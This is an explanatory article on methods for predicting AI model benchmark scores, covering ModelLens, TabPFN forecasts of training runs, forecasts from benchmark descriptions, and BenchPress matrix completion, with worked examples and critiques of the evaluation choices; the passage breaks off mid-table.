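ModelLens, which Cai and colleagues published in May 2026, turns each piece of information into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network can use. Each model has an identity embedding, which training adjusts to fit that model's own records, much like the lists in matrix factorisation. It also has one embedding for the words and numbers in its name and another for its description. The description embedding has 1,536 numbers and comes from a ready-made text encoder that ModelLens doesn't change. Two more embeddings represent the model's size, grouped into 21 ranges, and its family, one of 348.

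A dataset has an identity embedding and a description embedding. The type of task and the metric have embeddings too.

The score is the sum of two parts:

s = [prior(size, family) + interaction(model, dataset, task, metric)] / τ

The prior is a small network that receives only a model's size and family, so it contributes the same amount to that model's score on every dataset. This contribution rises with size, though less reliably for models below about a billion parameters, many of which are specialists. The interaction is a larger network that receives all the embeddings and can, for instance, raise the score of a medical model on a medical dataset. Dividing by the temperature, τ, affects only how strongly training responds to a given gap between two models' scores, not how the models are ranked.

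This sum only partly shows whether a model ranks high for general competence or for its fit with the dataset, although Cai and colleagues say it makes the rankings interpretable in this way. The interaction network also receives the model's size and family, so its output can add to the general-competence score or cancel it, and many different splits between the two would give the same total.

### Scoring a model with no record

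Suppose a developer releases Heron-8B, a model with the Llama architecture, and describes it as tuned for medical questions. A hospital wants to compare it with Finch-8B, an older model from the same family with a general description and 200 recorded scores. Both models and the numbers below are made up, and in the real network the contributions don't simply add.

| Contribution on a medical dataset | Heron-8B | Finch-8B |
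|---|---|---|
| Size and family | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Name and description | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Identity | 0.1 (shared) | 0.3 (its own) |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Finch's identity adds 0.3 because its past scores were better than its description would suggest. Heron has no past scores, so ModelLens gives it an identity embedding shared by all unknown models, and Heron still ranks first.

This works because of a training method called ID dropout. Each time a known model comes up in training, ModelLens has a 10% chance of replacing its identity embedding with the shared one. Finch then scores 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8, and training adjusts the rest of the network to make that prediction as good as possible without Finch's identity. If the identity were always present, the network could fit all 200 records by storing them in Finch's identity embedding. It could then use descriptions badly without increasing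 the training error, and Heron's score of 0.5 would be unreliable.

ModelLens hides dataset identities in the same way, also 10% of the time. Both identities are therefore missing in only about 1% of the training examples, although both are always missing when it predicts how a new model will perform on a new dataset.

ID dropout lets ModelLens score Heron, but it can't supply information that the description leaves out. If Heron's training went badly and its page doesn't mention this, the score will be too high. Two new models of the same size and family with similar descriptions will get almost the same score. This is probably one reason ModelLens ranks new models much less accurately than familiar ones. Heron's first real results won't make its score more accurate until someone retrains ModelLens and gives Heron an identity embedding.

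The descriptions may also matter less than the method suggests. Cai and colleagues found that names and descriptions contain much of the same information, so each adds less when the other is present. A name like Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already gives the model's family, version, size and type of tuning.

### The records and why they need standardising

ModelLens learns from 1.62 million records. About 91% of the raw records came from Hugging Face, where developers often report scores for their own models. Cai and colleagues took these records from structured result files, standard fields on model pages, and tables that a language model converted into records. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested models uniformly, supplied another 147,000, and PapersWithCode supplied about 11,000.

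The resulting collection contains 8,420 metrics, many of which are probably variants of the same few. The records also mix testing methods. One developer may train a model on a benchmark's practice questions before testing it, while another only writes a prompt. ModelLens has no separate input for the testing method.

The scores themselves aren't comparable either. On a translation benchmark, three models might get 20, 25 and 30 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. On a classification benchmark, three models might get 88%, 90% and 92% accuracy. A predictor trained on the raw numbers would mostly learn that accuracy scores are higher than BLEU scores. ModelLens therefore standardises each score within its own dataset, task and metric:

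z = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Both sets of scores become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. A lead of 5 BLEU points then counts the same as a lead of 2 accuracy points.

Because of this step, ModelLens gives rankings rather than scores. To turn a predicted z of 1.22 back into an accuracy, you would need the average and standard deviation for that dataset, and a new dataset has neither. The z also depends on which other models took the test, so a model with 80% accuracy gets a positive z among weak models and a negative one among strong models.

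### Three ways to penalise a bad ranking

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. ModelLens combines three losses. Suppose models A, B and C ranked first, second and third on a dataset, and ModelLens gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0.

The pairwise loss compares two models at a time:

L_pair = −log σ(s₊ − s₋)

where s₊ is the score of the model that did better, s₋ is the score of the other, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the gap into a probability. For A and B the gap is 1 and the loss is 0.31. If ModelLens had given B the 2 and A the 1, the loss would be 1.31.

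The listwise loss is based on the whole order. It treats the ranking as a series of draws in which each remaining model's chance of coming next is proportional to e^s. A comes first with probability e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.67, and B then comes before C with probability e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73, so the correct order has probability 0.49. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, divided by the number of models, which gives 0.24.

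The pointwise loss is simpler. A separate output of the network predicts each model's standardised score, and the loss is the squared error. The total is

L = 0.5 L_list + 1.0 L_pair + 0.1 L_point

Cai and colleagues removed the losses in turn and tested each version on 609 datasets that they had kept out of training.

| Losses used | Weighted Kendall's tau | Best model ranked first |
|---|---|---|
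| All three | 0.745 | 26.6% |
| Listwise and pairwise | 0.728 | 12.6% |
| Listwise and pointwise | 0.703 | 8.0% |
| Listwise only | 0.649 | 1.3% |
| Pairwise and pointwise | 0.632 | 22.3% |
| Pairwise only | 0.591 | 1.5% |

They conclude that the listwise loss matters most and the pointwise loss least, which is right if you go by tau. But without the pointwise loss, ModelLens puts the best model first less than half as often, while removing the listwise loss makes only a small difference to this figure. Someone who plans to try only the top recommendation should care more about the pointwise loss. (The results list the full version as an ensemble, so it may combine several trained predictors, and some of its advantage may come from that.)

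### How much do the descriptions add?

Plain matrix factorisation, which uses no descriptions, is the strongest competing method for predicting missing cells. The table below gives weighted Kendall's tau for each method. It includes results from a second, larger set of new datasets, on which Cai and colleagues tested other matrix methods. One of these, IGMC, is a neural network that predicts a cell from the filled cells connected to it.

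| Method | Missing cells | 609 new datasets | 2,764 new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelLens | 0.868 | 0.745 | 0.817 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.843 | – | 0.726 |
| IGMC | 0.762 | – | 0.800 |
| ZAP | 0.763 | 0.253 | – |
| Largest model first | −0.021 | 0.059 | – |
| Most downloaded first | −0.035 | −0.104 | – |

Factorisation reaches 0.843 on missing cells, only 0.025 below ModelLens. When a model and a dataset both have other records, those records already contain most of the information a description could add.

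Factorisation has no learned numbers for a new dataset, so it shouldn't be able to tailor its predictions to that dataset. Its tau of 0.726 on the larger set probably comes from ranking the models in much the same order every time, with the generally strong ones at the top. If so, most of ModelLens's 0.817 also reflects general strength, and the fit between a model and a dataset adds a modest amount.

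ModelLens looks much further ahead in the comparison on the 609 datasets because that comparison leaves out the matrix methods. ZAP's 0.253 is easy to beat if a fixed ranking can reach 0.7, although the two figures come from different sets of datasets and aren't directly comparable. Ranking models by their average standardised score would have been a useful baseline here. The 609 datasets also have about 1,200 records each, compared with about 170 for the average dataset in the collection, so much more is known about them than about a typical user's private dataset.

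A predictor with a high tau can also fail to rank the best model first. On missing cells, where its tau was 0.868, ModelLens ranked the best model first for only 15% of datasets. Its top choice was still usually a good one. Its NDCG@1, which gives partial credit for nearly-best choices, was 0.954 out of 1.

### Compared with running every candidate

Most earlier methods for choosing a pretrained model run each candidate on the target dataset and use its outputs to estimate how well it would adapt. Cai and colleagues compared ModelLens with 11 of these methods on eight image datasets. They also asked GPT-5 to rank the models directly.

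ModelLens has the higher average tau, at 0.369 against 0.300 for Model-Spider, the best method that runs the candidates. The comparison changes when the datasets are split by whether they were used in Model-Spider's training. Aircraft, Cars, Pets and DTD (a set of textures) were used, while Flowers102, Food101, Country211 and EuroSAT were not.

| Method | Runs the candidates? | First four datasets | Last four datasets | All eight |
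|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelLens | no | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| ZAP | no | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 | no | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Model-Spider | yes | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| NCE | yes | 0.59 | −0.07 | 0.26 |
| LogME | yes | 0.57 | −0.11 | 0.23 |
| ModelLens with candidates' outputs | yes | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

The best methods that run the candidates clearly beat ModelLens on the first four datasets, but their rankings are no better than chance on the last four. NCE and LogME also fail on those four, even though they are fixed formulas that need no training, so unfamiliar data can't be the whole reason. ModelLens has a higher average because its performance varies less across datasets. The lists are short, apparently about ten models each, so the result for any one dataset is noisy.

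Running the candidates still adds useful information. When Cai and colleagues gave ModelLens the candidates' outputs as an extra input, tau rose from 0.37 to 0.61. With thousands of candidates, it would be sensible to shortlist a few from their descriptions and then run those.

The ModelLens paper reports a similar test with routers, programs that choose which of several models should answer each question. Replacing a standard pool of six models with models of similar running cost that ModelLens recommended raised the share of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 38.8% to 52.4%. Replacing each model with the newest release of similar size from its family raised it to 50.8%, so most of the gain came from using newer models. The pool ModelLens recommended was smaller, though, with about 126 billion active parameters instead of 161 billion.

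### Predicting a training run from its settings

Developers can also predict a model's performance before it exists, from the settings of its planned training run. *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) does this with numbers instead of text. Its settings include the model's size, the amount of data and the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The usual target is the finished model's loss, which here measures how badly the model predicts text.

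Their predictor is TabPFN, a neural network that its developers pretrained on synthetic tables. It receives a table of past runs with their results, plus rows for the new runs, and predicts the missing results without changing its weights. The main alternative is NCPL, a small language model that other researchers fine-tuned to take the settings as text input. Li and Liu compared the two on Marin and StepLaw, collections of about 2,500 training runs each. The table gives the mean absolute error in the final loss, using the figures NCPL's developers published.

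| Runs | TabPFN, familiar sizes | NCPL, familiar sizes | TabPFN, larger models | NCPL, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin | 0.0080 | 0.0109 | 0.0178 | 0.0168 |
| StepLaw | 0.0063 | 0.0097 | 0.0227 | 0.0223 |

TabPFN is the better predictor for models of familiar sizes, and NCPL is very slightly better for larger ones. When Li and Liu ran NCPL themselves, it did a little worse than TabPFN on the larger Marin models and better on the larger StepLaw ones. TabPFN also needs far less computation. It answered 1,905 queries in about two seconds, while fine-tuning NCPL takes an estimated 7 to 24 hours on one graphics processor.

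Treating the settings as text can also make a predictor less accurate when the settings are listed in a different order, although the order has no meaning. When Li and Liu reordered the settings, NCPL's error rose by a factor of 1.8 to 4, while TabPFN's changed by at most 8%.

TabPFN doesn't predict the whole loss by itself. Li and Liu first fit a scaling law,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants fitted to past runs. TabPFN then predicts how far each run will depart from this curve. ModelLens splits its score in a similar way, with a general trend and a correction for the particular case. In a test on seven runs that used up to 333 times as much computing power as any past run in the table, the combination had a mean error of 0.009. TabPFN without the scaling law had an error of 0.053, and the scaling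 law alone had 0.149.

In a test with 25 recipes for mixing training data, TabPFN received each recipe only as a label, with no description of its contents. Removing the label raised its error on larger models from 0.018 to 0.112, so the recipe clearly matters. But every recipe in the test also appeared among the past runs. TabPFN would have no past results to learn from for a new recipe's label, and the same problem arises with a new model whose only feature is its identity embedding.

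Li and Liu also predicted the average accuracy of models with 750 million and 1 billion parameters on ten benchmarks, using the records of smaller models. TabPFN's mean absolute error was 1.62 points, compared with 3.40 for XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees. For the billion-parameter models, TabPFN's error was 2.46 points and its predictions were 2.44 points too low on average, so nearly all the error came from underestimates. Most of these models ended their runs with higher scores than any of the smaller ones, and TabPFN did not extrapolate far enough.

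### Has the Marin forecast come true?

All these tests used existing results. To forecast a result that was not yet known, Li and Liu chose Marin 535B-A23B, a language model with 535 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active at a time. The project behind the model publishes its training results as they arrive. On August 25, 2026, Li and Liu fixed their forecast, using four smaller runs and the first 3.84% of the large model's training run. They predicted a final loss of 2.031 on Paloma, a benchmark of many kinds of text, with a 90% prediction interval from 1.850 to 2.455.

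Over the next 14 measurements, the forecast had a mean error of 0.022, compared with 0.058 for the Marin team's own scaling law, and all 14 fell inside the forecast's intervals. However, the comparison favours TabPFN because the scaling law used only the smaller runs. With only those runs, TabPFN had an error of 0.079, worse than the scaling law's. The 14 measurements also cover only the first 14.6% of training, and Li and Liu settled the scoring rules after the first two measurements had arrived.

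Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gave December 1 as the expected end of pretraining and linked to the team's prediction of the final Paloma score. Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) reports that the run finished on November 5. The Paloma prediction can now be checked against the final result, but there seems to be no published comparison yet.

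When someone does compare them, the interval will be a weak test. The loss had already fallen to 2.25 at the last of the 14 measurements, well inside the interval, so the forecast would count as correct even if the loss fell no further. The central estimate of 2.031 is more informative. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that an earlier Marin run with 129 billion parameters finished within 1% of its preregistered loss. To match that accuracy, the estimate of 2.031 would have to be within about 0.02 of the final loss.

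The large run also changed its data mixture and began using longer texts partway through, according to Dial. TabPFN's only inputs were computing power, progress through training and the number of active parameters, so it could predict the effect of these changes only if the smaller runs had made similar changes at the same stages.

### Describing the benchmark instead of the model

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) keep the evaluated model fixed and ask a language model to forecast its score on a new benchmark from a written description of the benchmark. A researcher could use such a forecast to check whether a benchmark would be too easy before spending months building it.

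The study used 2,290 published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each score, a language model read the relevant papers and described the task, data, metric and prompting method, leaving out the benchmark's name and all results. In a manual check of 60 descriptions, one failed the anonymity requirement and none revealed the score. The forecasting model then read each description and predicted a score from 0 to 100.

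| Forecaster | Mean absolute error, 2023–2024 results | Mean absolute error, 2025 results |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all scores | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Most similar descriptions | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.8 |

GPT-5's error of 15 points is about a third smaller than the error from always guessing the average, but it is still too large for most purposes. Averaging the scores of benchmarks with similar descriptions hardly helps, so GPT-5 must be using more than the general topic. The tendency of some metrics to give lower numbers than others can't explain much of its advantage, because always guessing the average also missed by 21.7 points on a sample that contained only accuracy scores. Seven doctoral students made 140 forecasts on that sample and missed by 19.6 points on average, which was worse than GPT-5.

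GPT-5 is better than Qwen3-32B at ranking parts of a benchmark by difficulty. When Park and colleagues compared subsets of the same benchmark under the same test conditions, GPT-5 picked the easier one much more often than chance, and nearly 20 percentage points more often than Qwen3-32B did. The two models' average errors differed by only about 5 points.

Memorization of exact results from the training data, the biggest worry about GPT-5's forecasts, can't be the main explanation for their accuracy. GPT-5's error was almost the same on the 2025 papers, which came out after its training data ended. Park and colleagues also had it forecast 79 results from newly released papers before search engines had indexed those papers. Its error was 15.0 points, or 14.1 with web search, compared with 25.5 for guessing the average. On the 23 forecasts where it gave a confidence above 50%, the error was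 9.3 points.

GPT-5's predictions depend on details in the descriptions. When Park and colleagues rewrote 50 descriptions to offer between 2 and 20 possible answers, the predicted score fell as the number of answers rose for every description, by 15.6 points on average. They did not measure whether the real scores would fall by as much, and relying too heavily on the chance of guessing correctly was the most common fault among the 100 largest errors, at 34%. Another 32% came from underestimating how mistakes add up over several steps of reasoning.

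The accounts may also be more informative than a real proposal, since they describe finished benchmarks whose designers had already settled the details. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also among the most widely discussed models in the research literature, so GPT-5 could draw on much writing about their strengths and weaknesses even when it had never seen the benchmark. It would not have this background for a model that had just been released.

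## How many measured scores does a new model need before the rest can be filled in?

GPT-5's forecasts from benchmark descriptions were off by about 15 points on average. A few measured scores for the new model can make predictions much more accurate, because results on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. A model that does well in college chemistry usually does well in high-school chemistry too, and a weak model tends to be weak at everything.

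In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) tested how well a few scores predict the rest on several performance matrices. The largest holds the results of 5,452 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Smola held out a tenth of the models at a time, treated their scores on a few chosen benchmarks as measured, and predicted their other scores by linear regression. The table gives R², the share of the variation in those other scores that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing each benchmark's average.

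| Performance matrix | Models × benchmarks | Cells filled | R², one benchmark run | Five run | Ten run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 5,452 × 57 | 100% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Text-embedding tasks | 263 × 56 | 77% | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Nine leaderboards merged | 118 × 114 | 31% | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Early BenchPress matrix | 83 × 49 | 34% | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

One subject is nearly enough to predict the rest of MMLU, while ten benchmarks barely help on the early BenchPress matrix. This is partly because MMLU's subjects are all the same kind of test. The number of models also matters, because the regression estimates correlations from models that have scores on both benchmarks. When Smola used only a tenth of the models for training, R² with five benchmarks hardly changed on MMLU, which still had over 500 models, but fell from 0.61 to 0.14 on the merged leaderboards.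 On the two sparse matrices, held-out models also often lack scores on some of the chosen benchmarks, so "five run" can mean only two or three scores.

### Compute, ability and score

Researchers had already tried to explain these correlations by a few underlying abilities. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, fitted such an explanation to about 100 public models. An ordinary scaling law relates performance to the computing power used in training, but model families differ greatly in how much they get out of it. Ruan and colleagues therefore put ability between the two. With a single ability, their law looks like this:

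ability = θ_f × log(compute) + ν_f

score = σ(β × ability + α)

Each model family has its own θ_f and ν_f, and each benchmark has its own α and β. The S-shaped curve σ keeps the score between 0 and 1.

Suppose family A reaches an ability of 2 with 10²⁴ training operations, while family B reaches only 1 with the same number and needs ten times as many to reach 2. On a benchmark with β = 1 and α = −1, the model from A trained with 10²⁴ operations scores σ(1), or 73%, and the one from B scores σ(0), or 50%. A law based on compute alone would predict the same score for both.

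Someone who doesn't know a model's compute can skip the first equation. The model's scores on standard benchmarks give an estimate of its ability, and the second equation turns that estimate into a predicted score on another benchmark. Ruan and colleagues used simple tests this way to predict how well models such as GPT-4 would work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. They also found that several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large models follow a smooth S-curve, which they could predict from small models.

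*Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) uses several such abilities, which it calls skills, and makes each depend on the number of parameters and the amount of training data:

skill = a_f + b₁ × log(parameters) + b₂ × log(training data)

In this simplified form, only a_f is specific to a family. All families share the slopes b₁ and b₂, so slopes estimated from other families also apply to one with few published results. *Sloth* therefore needs no scores from a new model, and can even predict scores for one that hasn't been trained yet, if other members of its family have been tested. But the prediction doesn't reflect whether the model turns out better or worse than its size and data would suggest.

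### Two numbers per model

Zeng and Papailiopoulos designed BenchPress for a performance matrix with many more gaps. They built the matrix by taking scores from the release announcements and technical reports of a few recent models, adding every other model mentioned there, and repeating this until they found no new models. They then filled some of the remaining gaps with scores from leaderboards. About half the scores come from sources other than the model's developer.

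They also merged near-identical versions of the same model or benchmark, because a predictor could otherwise look very accurate just by copying a score from a model's near-duplicate. They then dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than 8, which left the matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks described earlier. It has 2,604 known scores, or about 31 per model, filling 23.3% of the cells.

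Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe this matrix as "effectively rank-2". In a rank-2 matrix, two numbers describe each row and two describe each column. Each cell is the sum of the products of the corresponding numbers, as in the matrix factorisation example above. If they are right, two numbers are enough to predict most of a model's results.

They support it with two tests. In the first, they hid some of the known scores and recovered them with Soft-Impute, which fills the gaps with guesses, finds the closest table of a chosen rank, copies that table's values into the gaps, and repeats. Rank 2 gave the smallest error of the ranks they tried. Rank 3 did worse, presumably because the third factor mostly fitted noise. To check that Soft-Impute wasn't relying on close relatives of each model, they removed the 17 newest models and predicted each one's remaining scores from older models and two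 thirds of its own scores. Rank 2 was still best on the transformed scale that BenchPress uses. On raw scores, ranks 1 to 3 did about equally well.

In the second test, they looked for blocks of the matrix with no gaps and calculated how much of the variation between models one or two factors could explain.

| Benchmarks | Models | Explained by one factor | Explained by two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
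| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

These blocks are very small. Once you subtract each benchmark's average, five factors can reproduce any table of six models exactly, so it isn't surprising that two come close. In most of the blocks, one factor explains nearly all the variation in scores. The test is good evidence for a strong common factor but weak evidence that there are exactly two factors.

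Smola needed 2 factors to explain 90% of the variation on MMLU, 6 on the text-embedding tasks and 8 on the merged leaderboards. The number of factors in BenchPress probably reflects how many can be estimated from 2,604 scattered scores. Language models may well differ in more than two ways, and a matrix with fewer missing scores might show this.

The first factor is easy to interpret as general capability. All 133 benchmarks contribute to it in the same direction and by similar amounts, and it ranks the models in much the same order as their average scores do. The second factor separates kinds of work, with long documents and coding towards one end and web research and competition maths towards the other. It doesn't measure how capable a model is overall, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet is higher on it than the much newer GPT-5.5.

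### Filling in one cell

BenchPress first applies the logit transform to every percentage score s:

x = ln(s / (100 − s))

This stretches the scale near 0 and 100. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to x, but going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75, which makes sense because the second model has halved its mistakes. BenchPress then standardises the scores on each benchmark, as ModelLens does. (It skips the logit for the few scores that aren't percentages, such as chess-style ratings.)

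The prediction on this standardised scale is

z = global level + model offset + benchmark offset + (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)

where u₁ and u₂ belong to the model and v₁ and v₂ to the benchmark. The last part is the rank-2 correction. Because standardising has already set every benchmark's average to zero, the global level and the benchmark offset are also zero here. The model offset is the model's average standardised score. The benchmark's difficulty comes back in when BenchPress reverses the standardisation.

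To fit the correction, BenchPress minimises the squared errors on the known scores plus a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of all the squared u's and v's. The penalty keeps the correction small for a model with few scores. BenchPress uses alternating least squares, which solves for the models' numbers while holding the benchmarks' numbers fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats. It averages the results from ten random starts. When a new model arrives, BenchPress adds its scores as another row and fits the small table again.

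The first section's toy table had a missing coding score for model D. On the new scale, D's two known scores look like this:

| | Math | Knowledge | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| D's score | 34 | 56 | ? |
| After the logit | −0.66 | 0.24 | ? |
| Benchmark's average | −0.04 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Benchmark's standard deviation | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| D's standardised score | −1.19 | −0.87 | ? |

D's offset is the average of −1.19 and −0.87, or −1.03. Without a correction, its coding score on the logit scale would be 0.60 − 1.03 × 0.66 = −0.08. Reversing the logit gives 100 / (1 + e^0.08), or 48%, the same estimate as before.

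Two scores are too few to fit a correction, so suppose we fitted a larger table and got the numbers (0.8, 0.3) for D and (0.5, −0.2) for coding. The correction is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.34, which raises D's standardised score from −1.03 to −0.69. The logit becomes 0.60 − 0.69 × 0.66 = 0.14, and the prediction rises to about 54%. The correction could be positive like this if D had done better than its overall average on other coding tests.

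### How accurate is it on hidden scores?

To test BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeatedly hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the matrix. The median error was 4.63 points. Two of the simpler methods they tried correspond to parts of the BenchPress formula, so the errors of those two methods give a rough idea of how much each part adds. The table lists median percentage errors, all with the logit transform.

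| What the prediction uses | Median percentage error |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's average | 15.6% |
| The benchmark's average and the model's offset | 11.8% |
| Both, plus the rank-2 correction | 7.8% |

The correction helps about as much as knowing how strong the model is overall. It may do more than describe each model's strengths. For example, if only the best models have taken a benchmark, the average score is too high an estimate for an ordinary model, and the correction can partly make up for this.

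The logit transform matters less. The same method gives an error of 8.3% with raw scores. Some rival methods closely matched BenchPress, including one that predicts each score from the most closely related benchmarks, but they left up to about a quarter of the cells blank, while BenchPress fills them all.

With half its scores hidden, the average model still has about 15 visible, so 4.63 points is not the error to expect from five measured scores. (BenchPress can attach a range to each prediction to warn of the less reliable ones.)

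The result doesn't depend much on this particular matrix. On an August 2026 version with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.43 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also rebuilt two independent collections, HELM and Every Eval Ever, in the same format. BenchPress had a median error of 2.87 points on HELM and 2.89 on Every Eval Ever, compared with 4.12 and 7.00 for guessing each benchmark's median score. The error on HELM is therefore smaller than on the original matrix mostly because HELM's scores are easier to guess.

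Zeng and Papailiopoulos also applied observational scaling laws to their own matrix. That method needs benchmarks with scores for nearly every model, so they used the eight with the most scores and filled in the remaining gaps. The median error was 5.94 points, and it rose to 12.17 when they filled in the whole matrix first. The comparison favours BenchPress, which they built for sparse tables. They say the scaling laws are better suited to predicting a model stronger than any in the reference pool.

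### Which five benchmarks?

In those tests, the visible scores were a random selection. A developer with a new model can choose what to measure, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the best set of benchmarks to measure. They started with the one benchmark that predicted every model's other scores with the lowest error, then repeatedly added the benchmark that reduced the error most.

| Probe set | Benchmarks | Median error |
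|---|---|---|
| Any benchmark allowed | GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces rating, MMLU-Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.93 |
| Cheap benchmarks only | GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, MATH-500, AIME 2026 | 4.55 |

GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. Both sets consist mostly of reasoning, maths and coding tests. The cheap set gives up only 0.6 points of accuracy. Trying all 53,130 possible sets of five cheap benchmarks reduced its error only from 4.55 to 4.47, so adding one benchmark at a time finds a nearly optimal set for this matrix. (Running only some of each benchmark's questions is another way to save money.)

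But Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that they chose the probes on the same matrix they used to measure the error. Some of the possible sets of five will do well partly by luck, and the search tends to pick those. The errors of 3.93 and 4.55 are for reconstructing this matrix, and the errors for new models are probably higher.

The overall median error of 3.93 points also includes the probes' own scores, counted as predictions with zero error. If every model had taken all five probes, those zeros would make up 16% of the scores, and about 60% of the scores that were actually predicted would miss by more than 3.93 points.

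Smola's test avoids both problems because it chooses benchmarks without using the held-out models and evaluates predictions only on unmeasured scores. With Smola's linear predictor, the BenchPress search becomes a rule called greedy explained variance. On the early BenchPress matrix, predictions from five benchmarks chosen by that rule had an R² of −0.09, versus 0.12 from five chosen at random. That difference is well within the noise, but none of the six selection methods did significantly better than random choice.

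This weakens the claim by Zeng and Papailiopoulos that the choice of benchmarks matters far more than the number. Their searched sets clearly beat random ones, but the comparison used the same matrix as the search. Smola shows how misleading that can be. The estimated correlations implied an R² of 0.76 for the rule's five benchmarks, but the true value was −0.09.

Some of those correlations come from very few models. In the later matrix, for instance, GDPval, a test of office work, has a correlation of 0.99 with WideSearch, a test of web research, but only five models have scores on both. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that all five are frontier models, so the correlation mainly reflects which ones are strongest overall.

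Smola used an older and smaller matrix and a simpler predictor, so the result doesn't show that the BenchPress probes are bad. On fuller matrices, choosing benchmarks carefully did help, especially when only one or two could be run. To settle the question for BenchPress, someone would have to choose the probes using older models and then measure the error on newer ones.

### The test on new releases

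Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress on newer models, but with randomly chosen scores instead of the probe sets. They took 27 models released between January 2025 (DeepSeek-R1) and November 2025 (GPT-5.1), each with more than 20 known scores. For each model, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, then used one, five or ten of the new model's scores to predict the rest. The median error was 9.20 points with one score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

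As with the probe sets, each revealed score counts as an error of zero, but the effect is much larger here. Suppose a model has 21 known scores, and the predictor's error on each hidden score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20 points, however many scores it has seen. After one score is revealed, the median of the 21 errors is about 9.5. After ten, there are ten zeros and eleven real errors, so the median is the smallest real error, probably about 1.7. The reported error falls by about four fifths, even though the predictions are no better.

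This is close to what happens with Grok 3 Beta, which has 21 known scores. Its reported error of 0.5 points after ten revealed scores is roughly the error of the best of the eleven remaining predictions. The table compares three of the models with the fewest known scores and the three with the most.

| Model | Known scores | Error after one revealed | After five | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
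| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23 | 10.6 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

For the last three, ten zeros make up only about an eighth to a sixth of the list, and the errors after ten revealed scores are between 4 and 6 points. That range is a better guide than 2.57 to the error a developer should expect.

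Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't report the error on hidden scores alone for this test, but it can be estimated from their published figures. For the median model of the 27, which has 34 known scores, the error would be about 9.5 points after one revealed score, 6 after five and 4.6 after ten, assuming the prediction errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. Most of the improvement from the first five scores is therefore real, but the next five help much less than the published figures suggest.

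Even these estimates may be slightly low. The test removes models released after the new one, but it seems to keep every score of the older models, including those published after the new model's release. A developer at the time would have had fewer scores to work from. The requirement of more than 20 scores also leaves out obscure models, which may be harder to predict.

*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* does report MatrixFormer's error on hidden scores alone, again using the early BenchPress matrix. For held-out models, the root mean square error was 0.91 standard deviations when MatrixFormer was given scores on up to 15 selected benchmarks. That would be about 14 points on a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. A linear method much like Smola's had an error of 1.18 standard deviations, hardly better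 than guessing each benchmark's average.

This root mean square error can't be compared directly with BenchPress's median error, although it looks far worse. Only a third of the matrix was filled, so selecting 15 benchmarks may also have revealed only about five scores for a typical model. MatrixFormer's clear lead over the linear method suggests that Smola's near-zero R² was partly due to the predictor. Nobody seems to have tested BenchPress itself on new models with a fixed probe set, counting only the hidden scores.

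### Does GPT-5.5 remember the answers?

A language model can also predict missing scores, though some of them may already be in its training data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had GPT-5.5 predict the same hidden scores as BenchPress. Each prompt listed the known scores of the model being predicted and the results of the five most similar models, including their scores on the benchmark being predicted. One version of the prompts used the real names of the models and benchmarks, and the other replaced them with labels such as "Benchmark A".

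| Predictor | Sees names? | Median error | Median percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | yes | 3.50 | 5.9% |
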